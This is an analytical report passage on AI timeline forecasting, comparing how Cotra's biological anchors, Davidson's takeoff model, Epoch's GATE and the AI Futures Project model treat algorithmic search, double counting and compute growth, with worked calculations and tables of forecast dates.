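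Evolution's search is unusual because it is finished, but researchers can use only part of the result. They know that general intelligence is possible, they can study brains, and they have the full sequence of the human genome, but they can't yet work out a learning algorithm from any of these. AI developers can skip only the part of the search whose results neuroscientists can figure out how to copy.

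## How the split changes the forecast date

Forecasting models differ in how they treat the search that developers still have to do. In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a fixed yearly rate, while in later models the improvement requires chips and researchers. This choice affects the forecast date in two ways, because experiments leave less compute for the final training run but also reduce how much compute that run needs.

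### Algorithms that improve by themselves

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when:

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ R ÷ 2^(t/h)

Spending is what a project pays for its final training run. R is the compute that run would need with 2020 algorithms, t is the number of years since 2020, and h is the number of years better algorithms take to halve the requirement. One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* described the requirement as falling about tenfold per decade, which matches an h of three years. According to Epoch AI, Cotra also capped the total fall at a level that depends on the anchor.

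The formula doesn't connect h to research. Cotra subtracts research costs from a project's budget to find what is left for the final run, but algorithms improve at the same rate whatever she subtracts. A company in her model could therefore reach transformative AI sooner by cancelling all its experiments and spending the money on the final run.

This matters little if companies keep dividing their compute as they did in the past, since the past rate of progress already reflects that division. But the formula can't be used to predict what happens if research compute starts to grow much faster or slower. It also doesn't account for what Cotra called breakthroughs, which would make training a transformative model feasible when it had been practically impossible.

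### Algorithms that developers pay for

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) divides compute between training, research and running AI systems that do useful work. In simplified form, its treatment of algorithms is:

effective compute = training compute × Q

Q = constant × I^r

Q is the quality of the algorithms, and I is the total research input so far from people, experiments and AI systems. Davidson sets r, the returns to research, at 1.25, so doubling I makes algorithms about 2.4 times as efficient. As AI systems learn to do more research tasks, I and Q both grow faster. In this model, experiments take compute away from training but also improve algorithms, and a company that cancelled them would soon fall behind.

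Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a compute-based forecast with a model of the whole economy, in which investment in AI responds to what automation earns. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed it, thought it represented earning money from AI and investing it in chip factories better than earlier models did. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how research enters both models. The share of research tasks that AI can do, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI workers determine the research input, which improves the algorithms. Each improvement is harder to find than the last.

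Both models take their compute requirement from the biological anchors method. A forecaster who combines either model with an anchor that already includes a large search may count search twice, because the model also simulates a search by researchers.

### Research taste and experiments

The AI Futures Project's own model drops the biological anchors. It estimates the effective compute needed for an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. The outer loop then enters through this equation:

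rate of improvement of Q = Q^(1 − β) × research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is how many experiments a company completes, which depends on its coding labour and compute. Research taste is how much the company learns from each experiment by choosing what to test and interpreting the results well. The parameter β measures how much harder improvements become as the algorithms get better. If β is 0.8, a company whose algorithms have become ten times better needs 6.3 times as much research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. In the long run, each doubling of research effort then yields 1/0.8 = 1.25 doublings of efficiency, as in Davidson's model.

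Because taste multiplies throughput, a company whose taste doubles can run half as many experiments and make the same progress. Faster coding helps less and less because the company eventually runs short of compute for experiments, but the equation puts no such limit on better taste. If each doubling of effective compute brings more than β doublings of taste, progress can keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips.

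The project's earlier model, from April 2025, gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for an AI with superhuman coding ability. The new model gave 2032, mostly because it projects a smaller AI speedup to research before coding is fully automated. The forecasters say these changes to the model moved their views more than new evidence did. Changing how the model treats the outer loop moved the date by several years, with no change in the assumed size of the final training run.

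Extending the METR trend avoids the problem of counting evolution, but a forecaster who also adds the full benefit of today's coding tools counts part of that benefit twice. The past trend already reflects the experiments that companies ran and whatever help AI gave their researchers, so only a speed-up beyond that help should bend the trend upwards.

### Counting the same search twice

A similar error can arise when a forecast includes search in its compute requirement and also assumes yearly algorithmic progress. Suppose a transformative model would need a final training run of 10^30 FLOP with today's algorithms. Over several years, researchers use 9 × 10^27 FLOP on experiments and find a design that needs only 10^27 FLOP to train. Search and training together then take 10^28 FLOP.

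A forecaster can reach this total in two consistent ways:

- Add the search to one run of the design it finds, which gives 10^28 FLOP, and assume no further algorithmic progress.
- Start from 10^30 FLOP, reduce it a thousandfold for algorithmic progress, and multiply by 10 because the final run gets only a tenth of the compute.

Reducing the 10^28 FLOP estimate a thousandfold counts algorithmic progress twice, because the estimate already assumes that researchers have found the better design. The resulting 10^25 FLOP is far too low. Multiplying 10^30 FLOP by 10 for the search while allowing no algorithmic progress makes the opposite mistake. The resulting 10^31 FLOP includes the compute for the search but assumes that the search finds nothing.

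Cotra's evolution anchor shows how large the first error can become. Its 10^41 FLOP covers the search for a brain design, and her model reduces it each year as researchers improve their algorithms. At her rate, the reduction by 2050 is about three orders of magnitude out of seventeen, so any double counting is fairly small. At the measured rate of about threefold a year, thirty years of progress would reduce 10^41 FLOP to 5 × 10^26, about the size of a leading training run in 2026. Her cap on progress would prevent so large a fall. But the trend in the compute needed to train language models is poor evidence about how quickly developers could eliminate the need for evolution's search.

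The base year causes a related problem. David Schneider-Joseph's comment in *Open Thread 422* puts Cotra's allowance for human designs being worse than the brain at about two and a half orders of magnitude. That allowance rests largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He points out that most of these comparisons would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they provide little information about the algorithms of 2020.

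If the allowance isn't tied to a particular year, the forecaster has no clear date from which to start subtracting algorithmic progress. If that progress cuts the compute requirement threefold each year, moving the starting date by five years changes the requirement by a factor of 243.

Double counting can also come from the compute trend. Published trends usually follow final training runs, so they already leave out the compute for experiments. A forecaster who also multiplies the requirement by 10 for search charges for the experiments twice. A consistent calculation goes like this:

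1. Estimate the compute for one final run with the algorithms of a stated year, without any search.
2. Project the developer's total R&D compute and divide it by the search multiplier to get the size of the final run.
3. Let algorithms improve from the stated year at a rate that depends on the compute and people left for research.
4. Find the first year in which the final run, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, meets the requirement.

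Suppose the requirement is 10^30 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. A developer has 4 × 10^27 FLOP of R&D compute and a multiplier of 10, so its final run uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP. It needs 2,500 times more effective compute, which takes 3.3 years at a growth rate of 10.7 times a year. Counting search compute twice would raise that to 4.3 years.

A missing algorithm of the kind Byrnes describes doesn't fit into step 3, because no trend shows how fast researchers are approaching it. The forecaster has to add the search for that algorithm separately, either as an amount of compute or as a number of years.

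### Growth since 2020

The growth rate of 10.7 times a year comes from an Astral Codex Ten essay, which compares Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI for a 2025 review of Davidson's model. It is the product of the two yearly rates given earlier, 3.6 for physical compute and about three for algorithms. According to the essay, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow only 3.6 times a year. Their estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, but they ignored that training runs were getting longer and expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year.

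On these figures, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. But the two forecasters probably expected less than 3.6. Crox's review gives about 2.5 for Davidson's original settings. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply growth of 1.32 times a year from cheaper computation, 1.41 from spending and about 1.3 from algorithms, for a combined 2.4 times a year.

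Her medium-horizon anchor, which requires 3 × 10^11 times as much compute as GPT-3 used, provides a rough check. Growth of 2.4 times a year reaches that level in about thirty years, around 2050, which is her median. Growth of 3.6 times a year would take 21 years. The measured rate of 10.7 times a year takes 11 years, which gives 2031.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image-recognition networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The newest, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody can yet measure progress on a transformative task.

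Later research found that the apparent rate of algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the available improvements already made. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox's calculation made two changes. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Also lowering the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP moved it to late 2028. The date of about 2030 comes from combining several scenarios, most of which include a slowdown in compute growth.

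Crox lowered the requirement because AI systems could already do some research work. He assumed that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and worked up from there, using Davidson's estimate that full automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than 1% automation. The 2.5% is a guess, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. Still, starting from existing systems is a reasonable way to depend less on biology, because any search behind those systems is already complete and the forecaster doesn't have to estimate its size.

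The rate of algorithmic progress remains very uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, notes that the usual estimate of threefold progress per year covers only pretraining between 2012 and 2023. For models from 2023 to 2025, it finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute, even the lower figure would mean that effective compute grows tenfold in about seven months.

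That rate is too high for forecasting the first transformative model, because it measures how quickly developers catch up with existing models, often using distillation.

### Converting search multipliers into years

If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, each tenfold increase in the compute required delays the date by 1/log₁₀(g) years. The table applies this formula to multipliers from earlier in the report. The middle column uses a growth factor of 3.6, which is both Astral Codex Ten's figure for what Cotra and Davidson expected and the measured growth of physical compute alone.

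| Search multiplier | Delay at 10.7 times a year | Delay at 3.6 times a year | Delay at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, about OpenAI's in 2024 | 1 year | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 40, for an unfamiliar design such as Moshi's | 1.6 years | 2.9 years | 4 years |
| 10^9, roughly the genome anchor | 9 years | 16 years | 23 years |
| 10^17, the evolution anchor | 17 years | 31 years | 43 years |

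These delays are relative to a forecast that assumes the developer can use all its R&D compute for the final run. For a forecaster who follows the trend in final runs, a constant multiplier of 10 adds no delay, since the trend already includes it. But if the multiplier doubled from 10 to 20 while total R&D compute stayed on trend, the final run would be half as large, which would add about three and a half months of delay at the fastest growth rate. The extra experiments might recover that time by improving the algorithms sooner.

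For the two largest multipliers, which column applies depends on what the search has to find. If it has to find the design itself, algorithmic progress is the result of the search, so the forecaster should count only the growth in physical compute, which is 3.6x per year. The delays are then 16 and 31 years. The shorter delays of 9 and 17 years assume that researchers also cut the compute the search needs by a factor of three every year.

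All these figures assume constant growth, which is reasonable for a delay of a year or two but not for several decades. At the rental prices used earlier, a leading run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $1 billion. If compute per run grows 3.6 times a year and the price of computation falls as Cotra assumed, the cost of a run would rise about 2.7 times a year. It would reach her ceiling of 1% of American GDP, now about $300 billion, in roughly six years. After that, compute could grow only about as fast as its price falls.

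With this slowdown, a multiplier of 10^9 delays the date by about 11 years instead of 9 if algorithms keep improving threefold each year. If the forecaster counts only physical compute, the delay is about 53 years instead of 16. With the evolution multiplier, the search would take 10^41 FLOP, which would cost $10^18 even at the lowest price of computation that Cotra allowed for. That is thousands of times the world's yearly output, so no constant growth rate gives a meaningful date.

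Cotra's headline date depended much less on the search than the table suggests, because she averaged over the anchors. Astral Codex Ten reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The average hides a disagreement about search, since a forecaster sure of the lifetime anchor and one sure of the evolution anchor would expect dates many decades apart.

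### How much the division of a budget matters

The share of compute that a company gives to its final run affects the date less than the size of the multipliers might suggest. Suppose a company always gives a share x of its R&D compute to final runs and the rest to experiments. With an elasticity of 1 between compute and labour, Davidson's returns of 1.25, and compute as two-thirds of research input, the effective compute of its final run is proportional to:

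x × (1 − x)^(1.25 × 2/3) = x × (1 − x)^0.83

The two factors are the size of the run and the quality of the algorithms. The best share is about 55%, which corresponds to a search multiplier of 1.8. The table compares other shares with this one, assuming that effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 each year.

| Share for the final run | Search multiplier | Loss of effective compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
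| 1% | 100 | 29-fold | 17 months |
| 10% | 10 | 3.1-fold | 6 months |
| 55% | 1.8 | none | none |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.1-fold | 4 months |

A company could give experiments anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths of its compute and delay the forecast date by no more than about half a year compared with the best split. If it gives them more than the best share, its training run is smaller, but better algorithms partly make up for the loss. If compute and labour are harder to substitute for each other than this formula assumes, giving too little to experiments would cause a longer delay.

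OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 R&D budget on final runs, far less than is optimal under the formula. The company may expect higher returns from experiments than Davidson assumed. But much of its research compute also goes to generating data or developing other products, uses the formula leaves out, so the comparison is weak evidence that OpenAI chose badly.

The formula also assumes that algorithms improve smoothly with research. If progress depends instead on finding one particular idea, the company that spends nine-tenths of its compute on training could lose much more than four months, because it might never find the idea.

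### Forecasts in late 2026

The table shows how each model treats the search and how its dates have changed.

| Model | What drives algorithmic progress | Original median | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | The passage of time | 2050 for transformative AI | 2040, in her 2022 update |
| Davidson | Labour, experiments and AI workers | 2040 to 2043 for AI that can do nearly all work | About 2030, with Crox's changes |
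| *GATE* | Labour, experiments and AI workers | 2034 for human-level AI | None given here |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Research taste and experiments | Mid-2032 for automated coding, in Lifland's overall view | Mid-2030 for Lifland and mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, in early 2026; a 70% chance by January 2030 from the model itself, in mid-2026 |

Davidson's original date is a range because Astral Codex Ten reports 2043 for his model and the AI Futures Project reports 2040. The AI Futures Project also reports the 2034 date for GATE, which is for that model's median settings.

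An automated coder could arrive years before transformative AI, especially if companies then run short of compute for experiments. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automated coding to *superintelligence* in less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

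Lifland's range for automated coding was also very wide, with a 10% chance it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance it would arrive after 2085. Lifland moved the median about a year and a half later than the model's output, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.
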